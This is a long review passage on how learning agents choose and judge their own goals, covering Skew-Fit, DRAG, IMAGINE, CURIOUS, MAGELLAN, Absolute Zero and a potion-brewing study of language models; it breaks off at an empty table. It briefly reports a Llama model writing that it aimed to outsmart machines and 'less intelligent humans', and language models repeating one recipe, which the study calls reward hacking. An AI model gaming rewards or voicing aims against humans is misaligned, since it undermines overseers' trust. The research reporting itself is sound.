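An autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels whether or not they matter for a task. It can leave a small object out of the rebuilt image with only a small error, while a shadow across the table changes many pixels and may take up part of the code. Pong and colleagues ran into this problem in a task where the arm had to lift an object. They surrounded the object with a larger sphere that the arm could pass through, to make it easier for the agent to see.

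Distances between codes are still more useful than distances between pixels. When Nair and colleagues changed only the reward in simulated pushing, the agent learned faster with code distances. But two images can have similar codes even when a wall separates the places they show, so other researchers prefer encodings based on temporal distance. The reward also depends only on the codes, so if the code omits the puck, the agent can earn full reward with the puck in the wrong place.

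Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) present a method in *Imagine Beyond!* that improves on Skew-Fit. They acknowledge that they don't address how to tell when an agent has truly achieved an image goal. They use true positions to evaluate the trained agent, but its training reward still comes from the codes.

### Change the robot cannot control

An agent that seeks rare images can get stuck watching a television that shows random pictures. Each picture is new, so the pictures stay rare however long the agent watches, and the agent cannot make a particular picture appear.

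In *GRIMGEP*, Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020) built this trap in three simulated rooms, where the agent could switch on a television that showed random photographs from a collection of 50,000. They tested Skew-Fit and a method that counts how often the agent has seen a coarse version of each image. They then added a filter that groups similar images and favours groups in which the agent's success rate is changing, a form of learning progress. They scored success from 0 to 1 by how well the objects in the agent's final view matched those in the goal image. None of the test goals showed the television.

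| Method | Television goals | Score | Television goals with filter | Score with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 80% | 0.15 | 10% | 0.48 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.25 | 45% | 0.33 | 10% | 0.52 |
| Skew-Fit, α = −0.75 | 23% | 0.37 | 15% | 0.54 |

The television clearly drew practice away from useful goals, and without the filter the agents also lost skills they had already learned. But stronger weighting toward rare images led to fewer television goals, so the strength of the weighting doesn't by itself determine how badly the agent is distracted. The results at α = −0.25 also varied widely between the 15 runs.

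Grouping the images explains part of the improvement. When Kovač and colleagues added the filter to the counting method but chose groups at random, the agent still avoided the television but rarely explored beyond its starting view. The filter relied on an object detector already trained on photographs, so it suits only realistic scenes.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration despite such distractions as an open problem, and proposes rewarding learning progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) tests another signal of progress in a setting where the experimenters control how much of each task is noise.

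### Better coverage since Skew-Fit

Some later methods favour rare goals more strongly. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, send the agent to the least-visited of the goals it has achieved, then let it explore from there. They argue that with a varied sample of past goals, as in Skew-Fit, the agent still practises too much in familiar places. Sigaud notes in lecture slides that an agent trained with their method reaches many goals but doesn't master them. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses a similar rule, in which the agent practises reaching the recorded state with the lowest estimated probability.

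Castanet and colleagues instead changed how the autoencoder learns. They tested their method, DRAG, on images of four mazes and on a simulated arm confined by walls. They measured what share of goals the agent could reach, with the goals spread evenly over the possible states. RIG got stuck early, in one maze at the first U-turn. Skew-Fit often got past such bottlenecks, but its results were unstable. DRAG reached about 80% of the goals on average.

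DRAG builds on a mathematical reading of Skew-Fit. Suppose an adversary chooses weights r(s), averaging 1, to make the recorded images as hard as possible for the autoencoder, but pays a price λ for uneven weights. It maximises

E[ −r(s) log q(s) − λ r(s) log r(s) ].

The solution is r(s) ∝ q(s)^(−1/λ), which is Skew-Fit's rule with α = −1/λ. Skew-Fit computes this weight separately for each image, so a view of a familiar place can suddenly get a huge weight if the autoencoder models it badly. DRAG trains a second network to produce the weights and updates it slowly, so similar images get similar weights. More accurate probability estimates did not improve either method, which supports the view that DRAG's advantage comes from smoother weights.

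Castanet and colleagues also found that better goal selection was not enough to make RIG work well. They drew 100 candidate codes at a time and tried four rules for choosing among them, but RIG reached less than 60% of the goals even with the best rule. An autoencoder trained on almost no images of the far end of a maze has no code for it, so no rule can select it. Choosing rare goals did not improve DRAG, whose autoencoder already covered the maze, but favouring goals that the agent reached about half the time did. A stricter version of this rule, which excluded every goal with a predicted success rate outside 30% to 70%, made DRAG worse, probably because the agent has to attempt some hard goals to explore.

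### When uniform coverage wastes practice

Uniform coverage treats all states as equally worth practising. An ant robot can stand at one spot in countless poses, and an agent that seeks new states may keep finding new joint angles without ever crossing the room. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, found that several exploration methods failed to cover the ant's states for this reason. Their alternative covers a small code space in which one step of the robot can move the code by at most one unit. The policy receives a direction z and earns

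r = (u(s′) − u(s))·z,

where u(s) is the code of state s. Moving a leg back and forth gains little, whereas running far in one direction gains a lot. The method learned varied ways of moving for a simulated four-legged robot and a humanoid from images alone. It covers the places the robot can reach, but not every pose it could adopt there.

The number of goals to cover also multiplies with each added dimension, which is why LEO's grid of goals suits a maze floor but not an ant's full state. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, therefore choose practice goals that lead toward a given target g*. From the goals already achieved, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

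α [V(s₀,g) + β σ(s₀,g)] + (1 − α) [V(g,g*) + β σ(g,g*)].

Here s₀ is the starting state, V is the average of several value networks' estimates, and σ is how much those estimates differ. α sets the balance between the two brackets. The first favours goals that the agent can probably reach but hasn't mastered, and the second favours goals from which the target seems close.

Within 50 million steps, DISCOVER reached a 10% success rate in mazes with up to six dimensions, while methods without a target direction did not reach that rate in mazes with more than three. When a robot arm had to move a cube, always aiming at the final target worked better than some of the undirected methods, which practised reaching irrelevant positions.

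DISCOVER needs someone to supply a target, and the door-opening robot had none. Uniform coverage makes more sense when nobody knows which goals a user will later request. For a single known goal, intermediate goals may not be necessary. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied a contrastive agent that pursues one distant goal throughout training. It explores before it has reached the goal, because changes in its learned encoding of states make unexplored places more rewarding.

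## Goals an agent invents and ranks by learning progress: IMAGINE and MAGELLAN

RIG and Skew-Fit draw their goals from images the camera has recorded, so the robot always aims for something close to what it has already seen. Children can also invent goals they have never seen achieved, as when a child who has fed a dog tries to feed a doll. Researchers at Inria, the French national computing institute, built two systems that give agents some of this freedom in choosing goals. An IMAGINE agent makes up goals by recombining words. MAGELLAN helps an agent choose among tens of thousands of written goals by estimating which ones it is getting better at.

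### Two kinds of intrinsic motivation

The word "autotelic" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". *Learning Object-Centered Autotelic Behaviors with Graph Neural Networks* (Akakzia and Sigaud, 2022) traces the idea of autotelic agents to work by Steels in 2004. Researchers developed the idea in developmental robotics, which uses robots to model how children learn. Early programs stored pairs of a behaviour and its outcome, then varied the stored behaviours to reach new goals. Some physical robots learned to use tools this way in a few dozen hours. But such programs often generalised poorly and could not easily handle images, according to a survey of autotelic agents by Colas and colleagues. Goal-conditioned policies offered a way to address both problems.

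An agent has intrinsic motivation if it rewards itself for exploring. The survey distinguishes two kinds. Knowledge-based motivation concerns prediction and rewards the agent for seeing something new or something it failed to predict. Competence-based motivation concerns control and rewards the agent for reaching goals it set itself.

A robot rewarded for prediction errors will push a box until it can predict the result, then stop. Its policy has no goal input, so a user can't ask it to put the box in a particular place. A robot with competence-based motivation picks a place, tries to get the box there and rewards itself for succeeding, so the resulting policy can also accept goals from a user. Skew-Fit is competence-based because it rewards the robot for matching goal images, although it uses rarity to choose which images to practise.

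### The autotelic loop

The survey gives a general algorithm for autotelic agents that use reinforcement learning:

1. Observe the starting state.
2. Sample a goal encoding z_g.
3. Act with the policy π(a|s,z_g) and store the steps.
4. Draw a batch of stored steps and relabel them with other goals.
5. Compute each step's reward with the agent's own goal-achievement function, r = R(s,a,s′|z_g).
6. Update the policy.
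7. Update the goal encodings, the goal-achievement function and the rule for choosing goals.

The first six steps closely resemble hindsight experience replay. The difference is that an autotelic agent contains both the goal sampler and the reward function, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning the reward function is part of the environment, as *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022) points out.

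Besides the policy, such an agent may have to learn four things: how to encode goals, which encodings stand for valid goals, which goals to practise, and how to judge success. The survey calls an agent autotelic if it chooses which goals to practise, even if its designers have settled the other three. This bar is low enough that Agent57, the survey's own example, can meet it. Agent57 picks a new balance between outside reward and curiosity at the start of each episode. Its designers never mention goals, but it counts as autotelic if one treats the balance as a goal and the picking mechanism as part of the agent. The label therefore depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, as it did with SIMA 2 and its task setter. Counting how many of the four problems an agent solves is more informative.

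### IMAGINE: learning what sentences mean

*Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) introduces IMAGINE, an agent that learns to encode goals and judge success. It also adds to its own set of goals, but picks among them at random. It acts in Playground, a flat square where it can move, grasp objects and make some of them grow. Each scene has three objects, drawn from ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture and two supplies, food and water. Animals grow if the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water.

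A program called the social partner stands in for a parent. After each episode, it describes what the agent has achieved in sentences such as "You grasp red door", and the agent drops the "you" and stores the rest as a possible goal. Unlike in ACTRCE, nobody gives the agent instructions. The environment allows 256 goals built on the verbs "go", "grasp" and "grow", but the partner never mentions 64 of them, such as growing a plant, which are kept for testing.

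The agent learns its reward function from these descriptions. Each sentence the partner says about a final state is an example of success, and each known sentence it leaves out is an example of failure. A recurrent network encodes the sentence g as 100 numbers, from which the agent computes a list of weights α_g between 0 and 1. The reward function then examines the objects one by one:

R(s,g) = 1 if f(sᵢ ⊙ α_g) > 0.5 for at least one object i, and 0 otherwise.

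Here sᵢ describes object i and the agent's body, including how both have changed since the episode began, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The same network f evaluates every object, so what it learns about a growing dog can carry over to a growing tree. The policy has a similar design and learns with DDPG and a form of hindsight relabelling, in which the reward function checks which of 40 candidate goals fit the recorded state.

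### Inventing a goal by swapping words

The agent invents goals by swapping words in sentences it already knows. If two sentences differ by one word, it treats the differing words as interchangeable. "Grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" differ only in the verb, so the agent can replace "grasp" with "grow" in other sentences. It also knows "grasp green tree", so it can form "grow green tree", a goal that nobody has described to it.

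The rule doesn't take meaning into account, so it also produces "grow red lamp", which is impossible, and "go bottom top", which is nonsense. Applied to all the sentences the partner can say, it produces 136 new ones. Of these, 56 are among the 64 test goals and the other 80 can't be achieved. The rule misses the remaining eight test goals because they all contain "flower", a word the partner never uses, and it can only recombine words the agent has heard.

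The tree shows why inventing a goal can teach the agent something. Before the agent practised goals like "grow green tree", it treated plants like animals and brought them food or water equally often. The reward function had already learned roughly what growth looks like, so it rewarded the agent only when the plant grew, which happened only after watering. Once the agent began to pursue these goals, it gradually shifted to water, though neither the partner nor the designers rewarded it for doing so.

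### What invention added

Agents succeeded 95% of the time in new scenes on goals the partner had described. On the 64 test goals, agents that invented goals succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 51% for agents with invention switched off. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

The gain from inventing goals depended on the network design. With a policy network that processed the whole scene together rather than object by object, the success rate on the test goals was 15% with invention and 17% without. An agent can benefit from an invented goal only if it can use known goals to work out what the new sentence means, and can act on it.

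Colas and colleagues also varied the invented goals. A version that produced exactly the 64 test goals did no better than the word-swapping rule. When the researchers discarded half of the invented goals, the agents still improved significantly and did about as well on similar goals they had not invented. With more nonsense added, the gain was no longer significant, and random strings of words did not help. The benefit therefore comes from practising meaningful goals, not from varied inputs alone.

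To measure exploration, the researchers counted how often the agent did something a person might consider deliberate, such as bringing water to a plant. Agents that invented goals did more of these things, including some that could never work, such as bringing food to furniture. These attempts count as exploration because an agent that has seen animals grow when fed can't know in advance that furniture won't grow too.

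Agents that invented goals could also learn with less help from the partner. When the partner spoke in a random 10% of episodes, the inventive agents did as well on the test goals as agents that did not invent goals but always had a partner present. When the partner spoke only in the first 10% of episodes, the inventive agents did significantly better than those agents. Chan and colleagues had likewise found that ACTRCE kept much of its benefit when advice stopped early.

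### Learning progress

IMAGINE invents goals but chooses among them by a simple rule, picking a known goal half the time and an invented one the other half. If it draws evenly from all 136 invented sentences, nearly 30% of its episodes go to goals it can never achieve. The IMAGINE paper suggests filtering goals by learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate.

Suppose success on one goal has risen from 20% to 50%, while another goal has stayed at 0% and a third at 100%. The first has a learning progress of 0.3 and the other two have none, so the agent practises the first. It has already mastered the goal at 100%, and practice is not currently improving its success on the goal at 0%. Researchers first used learning progress in the 1990s as a knowledge-based motivation, to reward improvement in prediction. In 2007, according to the survey, Oudeyer and Kaplan proposed applying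 it to competence.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to goal-conditioned policies in *CURIOUS*. They gave a simulated Fetch arm four types of goal: reaching a point, pushing a cube, picking up and placing a cube, and stacking two cubes. One network handled all four. Its goal input had a code for the current type and a separate group of numbers for each type, with zeros for the types not in use.

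In about a tenth of its episodes, the agent tested itself without exploratory noise. It then compared its success rate C over its latest l tests of each type with the rate over the l tests before those, and chose type i with probability

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) |LPᵢ| / Σⱼ |LPⱼ|, where LPᵢ = Cᵢ(now) − Cᵢ(l tests earlier).

N is the number of types, and ε is the share of practice assigned regardless of learning progress. The table applies the formula to made-up success rates, with ε = 0.2.

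| Type of goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Learning progress | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 100% | 0 | 5% |
| Push | 20% | 50% | +0.3 | 65% |
| Pick and place | 90% | 80% | −0.1 | 25% |
| Stack | 0% | 0% | 0 | 5% |

The formula uses absolute values so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting, such as picking and placing in this example. The random share keeps the agent trying to stack cubes, which may become possible once it can pick one up. CURIOUS uses the same probabilities to choose the types of goal for relabeling stored steps.

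In the run the researchers describe in detail, the agent learned to reach, then to push, then to pick and place, and finally to stack, although nobody had given it this order. The researchers also added impossible goals, which involved randomly moving cubes that the agent couldn't reach. With seven of these, an agent that picks goal types uniformly at random spends 64% of its practice on impossible goals. Choosing by learning progress had a larger advantage over random choice as they added more. In another test, the agent's perception of one cube suddenly shifted. CURIOUS recovered 95% of its earlier performance in 43,000 episodes, compared with 78,000 for random choice.

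Ranking goals by learning progress also handles chance better than preferring goals of medium difficulty. If a goal depends on a coin toss, success stays at 50%, so an agent that prefers medium difficulty will keep practising it even though true learning progress on it is zero. But the agent can only estimate learning progress. With ten attempts in each period, two measurements of an unchanging 50% success rate differ by about 18 percentage points on average, which looks like rapid progress or forgetting. With 100 attempts, they still differ by about 6 points. Longer records reduce the error but make the agent slow to notice real changes, and Colas and colleagues observed that their agent kept practising goals it had already mastered.

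Some agents don't need learning progress. Akakzia and Sigaud trained a robot arm to arrange five blocks, describing each goal either as target positions or as 30 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether one block is above another. With target positions, the agent learned only when it used learning progress to decide how many blocks to stack. With yes-or-no conditions, it learned without such a curriculum, choosing with equal probability among arrangements it had already produced. This probably worked because none of those goals was impossible.

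### MAGELLAN: when goals are too many to count

CURIOUS had to track success rates for only four types of goal and a few distractors, but written goals can number in the millions. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) built a text world called Little-Zoo to study this problem. Each goal combines an instruction with a starting scene, giving about 20 million combinations. Growing a lion requires a herbivore, which requires a plant, which requires water, so "grow lion" is impossible in a scene without water.

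The main experiment used 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible and 0.1%, or about 25, involved growing a carnivore. Training lasted 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal. An agent that kept a separate record for each goal would have, on average, ten attempts from which to estimate each of the two success rates it compares, and by the end of training most of those attempts would be out of date. Pausing training to test every goal ten times would take 250,000 episodes for a single set of estimates.

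Keeping a separate record for each goal also misses transfer between goals. If an agent learns to grow a cow, it probably gets better at growing other herbivores, but the records for those goals don't change until it tries them. Earlier systems dealt with this by having experts sort goals into groups. This works if the groups are right, but it hides differences within a group and ignores transfer between groups.

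MAGELLAN replaces the records with a prediction. The agent is a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters, which learns to act by reinforcement learning. A second copy, with its own small set of trainable weights, reads the text of a goal and turns it into a vector. A further network converts the vector into C_θ(g), the predicted probability of success. After an attempt with result r (1 for success and 0 for failure), training reduces

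−r log C_θ(g) − (1 − r) log(1 − C_θ(g)),

averaged over recent episodes. The program also keeps older versions of the weights θ. It estimates learning progress by putting the same goal to the current and an older version:

|LP(g)| = |C_θ(now)(g) − C_θ(earlier)(g)|.

Suppose the agent has recently begun to succeed at growing cows. Training raises its predicted chance of success with cows and, because the model places similar sentences close together, with other herbivores too. If the prediction for "grow sheep" is 20% with the older weights and 50% with the current ones, the estimated progress on that goal is 0.3, even if the agent has never tried it. The agent picks goals in proportion to estimated progress, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100% to 20% during training. Like CURIOUS, the agent uses past improvement as a guide to future improvement rather than directly forecasting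 what practice will achieve.

### What MAGELLAN's predictions achieved

Gaven and colleagues compared methods over eight training runs each. Among the methods that did not use goal groups defined by experts, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. Keeping a separate record for each goal and choosing goals at random each reached that level in only some categories.

A version with expert-defined goal groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. The two estimated competence about equally well, so the advantage came from exploration. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one of five groups, so choosing a group at random led to an impossible goal 20% of the time. When MAGELLAN explored, it chose randomly among individual goals, 80% of which were impossible. The version with expert groups therefore didn't have to learn which goals were possible, one of the hardest parts of the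 problem.

The researchers also tested predictions for goals outside the training set. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual success rates over training, where 0 is perfect.

| Category | MAGELLAN | Separate records | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

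A method that keeps a separate record for each goal predicts a success rate of 0 for any goal it has no record of. This was perfectly accurate for goals that involved growing carnivores, but only because the agents trained with that method never learned to grow one.

In a last test, the researchers replaced all the goals with new ones partway through training. If the agent was making progress on carnivores at the time, MAGELLAN treated the new carnivore goals as similar and did as well as expert groups. When the agent was making no progress on anything, MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise from, and the agent found something learnable sooner with expert groups. Training only the network on top of a fixed language model gave poor results, so the model's prior knowledge of language was not enough. Gaven and colleagues caution against applying the findings to real-world settings, since they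 used a small model in a tidy artificial world.

### Goals with no successes yet

Learning progress gives no information about a goal until the agent has had some success with it or a similar goal. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, October 2026) examined this weakness with 256 written goals in Craftax. When all goals counted equally, choosing goals by learning progress worked better than choosing at random or favoring goals of medium difficulty.

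Learning progress also ignores what a skill is good for. Collecting wood may be worth practising because it leads to a furnace, even if the agent is improving faster at something useless. Pappalardo and colleagues therefore asked a language model, before training, which goals help with which others. They scored each goal m as

|LP(m)| × [w(m) + αD(m)],

where w(m) is the goal's own importance, D(m) is its predicted usefulness for goals not yet mastered, and α balances the two. A tenth of the practice went to goals with little or no success for which the agent seemed ready. Being able to collect 32 pieces of wood, for example, suggested that it was time to try for 64.

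These estimates helped most when only one goal mattered. After about 1.5 billion steps, agents with them placed a furnace in 79% of attempts and reached the dungeon in 44%, compared with 0% and 2% for agents using learning progress alone. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the agents using learning progress alone gave no weight to any goal except the target and so chose evenly among all the others. With 256 equally important goals, the estimates sped up early learning but made little difference by the end. They had a lasting effect only on agents that could use one learned skill while pursuing another, raising average success from 25.5% to 31.3%.

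### Testing an agent that sets its own goals

An ordinary agent can be scored on the goals it trained for, but that is not enough for an agent that may have learned things its designers didn't think of. The survey lists several partial measures: how much of the environment the agent explores, how it does on goals held back from training, how quickly it learns later tasks, and how well it copes with distractions. It ultimately favours having people interact with each agent to find out what it is good at, and acknowledges that this involves subjective judgement.

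The IMAGINE experiments evaluated agents on held-back goals and counts of interesting behaviour. The researchers chose these goals and behaviours in advance, so an agent would have got no credit for mastering anything else.

Giving an agent tasks only after it has explored freely avoids part of this problem. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave coding assistants a body on a simulated island, a description of themselves as curious, and no task. Thirteen agents spent 30 hours there and kept notes in text files. The researchers then gave them four tasks, with an hour for each, and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, while the others averaged 3.5. Eight of the experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two of the inexperienced ones.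 The two groups scored about the same at building a single tall tower.

The researchers also deleted individual notes to see what the agents had learned. Without its notes on how to produce extra blocks, one agent built two towers on average instead of six. Another did better without a false note that blocks could not be stacked reliably by hand. Six agents had discovered that throwing a block in mid-jump sends it much higher. The designers didn't know their simulator allowed this, so they couldn't have included it in a list of test goals written beforehand.

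### How much of the goal is the agent's own?

Cloos and colleagues object that in most autotelic systems, an engineered signal such as novelty or learning progress still defines what counts as development. MAGELLAN is a clear example. The environment supplies the goals and judges success, and the agent only chooses which goals to pursue. The agent meets the survey's definition of autotelic even though it doesn't invent any goals.

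IMAGINE's agent does more on its own, but it still relies heavily on the partner. The partner's descriptions supply every word the agent can use and mark certain outcomes as worth mentioning. The partner also sets up the scene to suit the agent's goal. When the agent announces that it wants to grow a green tree, the partner provides a green tree and some water, so the agent never has to find out whether its goal is possible in the current scene. The partner also knows that plants need water, which the agent hasn't learned yet.

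One reply is that children also get their language and much of their surroundings from other people. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) likewise describes IMAGINE as an agent that adopts its partner's language and then uses it for goals the partner never mentioned, though only in simple, fixed sentence patterns. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) adds that any environment shapes an agent's goals by limiting what it can experience. A goal can therefore still be the agent's own even if it draws on outside material.

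Judging success is harder when an agent invents its own goals. In a separate test, IMAGINE's reward function scored 0.98 on sentences like those it was trained on and 0.64 on the held-back ones, on a scale where 1 means no missed successes and no false alarms. An agent that misunderstands a goal it invented will practise the wrong thing and reward itself for it. The partner never describes those goals, so it can't correct the mistake.

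## Language models that choose their own goals

An agent that invents its own goals and learns to judge whether it has achieved them can be wrong, as IMAGINE's agent sometimes was. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by limiting a language model to goals that a computer can check. The model writes short programming problems and tries to solve them, while a Python interpreter determines the correct answers. In two experiments from 2026, researchers gave language models a choice of goals with no training reward. One offered six potions to brew, and the other put agents on a simulated island for 30 hours without a task.

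### Problems with checkable answers

Every problem in Absolute Zero starts from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from that input. The model sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- *deduction*: predict the output from the program and the input
- *abduction*: find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- *induction*: write the program from some example inputs and outputs and a short description

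The same network acts as proposer and solver, depending on the prompt. For the first two types of problem, the proposer writes a program and an input, and the interpreter runs the program on that input to get the output. The system accepts the problem only if the program runs without errors, avoids a list of risky software packages and gives the same output when run twice. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description. The solver sees half of the examples, and its program must also work on the hidden half, so it gains nothing by listing the answers it has seen.

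The text of the problem is the goal encoding, and the interpreter provides the goal-achievement function. In one abduction problem, the model proposed a program that computes the running totals of a list of numbers, looks for two that differ by a target value and returns the first of the two. The task was to find an input for which the program returns 1. The solver first tried the list [1, 2] with a target of 1, but the running totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures it tried [2, −1, 1], again with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, so the program returns the first of them, which is 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right output satisfies the goal.

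### Rewarding problems of middling difficulty

The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the program has the solver attempt each problem several times and computes its average success rate r̄. The proposer's reward is

r_propose = 0 if r̄ = 0 or r̄ = 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

With eight attempts, a problem that the solver gets right once earns 0.875, one it gets right four times earns 0.5, and one it always or never gets right earns nothing. Zhao and colleagues intended the rule to favour moderate difficulty, although the formula seems to pay most for problems that are barely solvable. Chance moves the optimum toward the middle, because the solver will often fail all its attempts at a very hard problem. If the true probability of success is p and the solver makes n attempts, the proposer's expected reward is

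(1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 8, this is highest when p is about 0.26.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar preference to robots. In RATS (Robotics Agent Teams), its system from June 2026, language models propose tasks for a simulated robot arm, write code to carry them out, and save the code that works as reusable skills. The system scores each task by multiplying its novelty by 4r(1 − r), where r is the average success rate of the skills the task requires, and chooses the task with the highest score. Novelty is higher for combinations of object and skill that the system has rarely tried. The table compares 4r(1 − r) with the expected reward in Absolute Zero.

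| Chance of success | Absolute Zero, eight attempts | RATS |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Unlike learning progress, both rules can favour tasks where success depends on luck. Absolute Zero rejects programs that behave randomly, which removes the most obvious cases. But a deterministic program can still scramble its input so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even.

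After 50 rounds of play, RATS succeeded on 43.8% of test tasks in LIBERO-PRO and 38.0% in a second simulator, compared with 23.2% and 21.0% for an existing coding agent that had not played. Much of this gain came from better planning and error checking during the test. In a smaller comparison on LIBERO-PRO, the full system succeeded on 36.3% of tasks with no play, 38.3% after playing with random tasks, and 44.3% after playing with tasks selected by the rule, which favors novel, moderately difficult ones.

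### What Absolute Zero gained from its own problems

Zhao and colleagues trained several small models from 2024. The main one, a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 for programming, improved its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of this size, trained on 57,000 human-curated examples, scored 48.6. The gain was largest in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though the model had practised only on code. A model trained on 484,000 curated examples scored higher in mathematics, at 45.8.

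Larger models benefited more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for a model with three billion parameters and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion. A Llama model with eight billion parameters gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from an existing method that used curated problems.

It is less clear how much the reward for choosing good problems contributed. In a test with the general-purpose version of Qwen2.5, the full method scored 46.8. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the score fell by 1.4 points. When they removed the proposer's examples of its earlier problems and the instruction to write something different, the score fell by 3.0 points. In this test, keeping the problems varied seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

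The "zero" in the name refers to the problems used in this stage of training. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code, and the researchers chose the three types of problem and the reward rule. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey methods like this one in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* and sort them into five levels. People supply less during training at each successive level, but even at the highest they may still provide objectives, tools and environments. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model, its problem generator and its evaluator can adapt to one another while performance on independent tests stops improving.

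The interpreter also checks only the answer, not the reasoning that led to it. The Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues took this as a sign that such systems still need human oversight.

### Six potions and no assigned goal

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer for choosing worthwhile goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) examines which goals language models choose without such a reward. It compares five models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions, using human data from an earlier experiment.

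On each of 144 free trials, the player chooses one of six potions, picks ingredients in order and finds out whether the recipe was right. Two potions need four ingredients and the other four need two. Each potion has four possible ingredients, and the player can use each only once per attempt. A two-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 = 12 possible recipes, and a four-ingredient potion has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. A player who never repeated a failed recipe would find all six potions within 4 × 12 + 2 × 24 = 96 of the 144 trials. Some potions share parts of their recipes, so finding one can help with another.

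Players practised each potion twice before the free trials. After the trials, they took a surprise test, without feedback, on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. The people received no extra payment for learning recipes.

The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, all from 2025. Centaur is a language model trained further on psychology experiments to predict human behaviour. Each model played 50 times. It received the rules, the list of potions and a record of its earlier trials as text, followed by the question "Which potion would you like to create?"

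Molinaro and colleagues measured how often players succeeded, how often they chose the same potion twice in a row, and how evenly they spread their choices. For the last of these they used entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of trials spent on potion i. The entropy is 0 if a player always chooses the same potion and ln 6 ≈ 1.79 if the player chooses all six equally often. The table shows averages, and the test column covers the six familiar potions.

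| Player | Success in free trials | Success on the test | Repeated the last potion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 64% | 54% | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 99% | 53% | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 22% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 19% | 94% | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 16% | 93% | 0.12 |
| Centaur | 26% | 17% | 35% | 1.41 |

People typically learned the recipes one after another and then rehearsed them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 usually found one recipe and kept using it. The two models' median test score was 17%, or one in six, which is what a player who knew a single recipe would get.

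Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually had no working recipe. In all 50 runs, its favourite potion was the first on the list, and its median success rate in the free trials was zero. When Molinaro and colleagues replaced the potions with acrobatic moves but kept the structure of the game, its success rate rose to 45%, but it still repeated the previous move in 96% of trials. Centaur switched between potions often but learned little about any of them.

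Gemini was the exception. It learned nearly every recipe, repeated potions about as often as people did and chose almost as widely. But when Molinaro and colleagues combined the measures and found each run's closest match among the people, these matches were worse on average than the matches between one person and another. This was true for every model, including Gemini.

Many people also searched systematically, trying the first ingredient with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. They did this about 13 times per game on average, while no model averaged more than four.

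### How much the runs differed

The 50 runs of a single model often varied less than the 175 people did. On the test, the standard deviation was 32 percentage points among people but 3 to 12 among runs of the same model. This difference matters to researchers who want to use language models in place of survey participants, because they need the spread of human answers as well as the average. In the free trials, however, the success rates of GPT-5 and Qwen3 varied more between runs than people's did.

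Molinaro and colleagues call repeating a known recipe reward hacking, which means exploiting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. The term is debatable because the models were not told to learn. The prompt described a game about making potions, and a model that makes the same potion 144 times follows the game's rules. People were not told to learn every recipe either, but most spread their attempts across the potions.

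### What reasoning and role-play changed

Three of the models also played under two other prompts. One asked for up to 100 words of step-by-step reasoning before each choice. The other told the model that it was a university student taking part in a psychology study for course credit.

| Model | Prompt | Success in free trials | Success on the test | Repeated the last potion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
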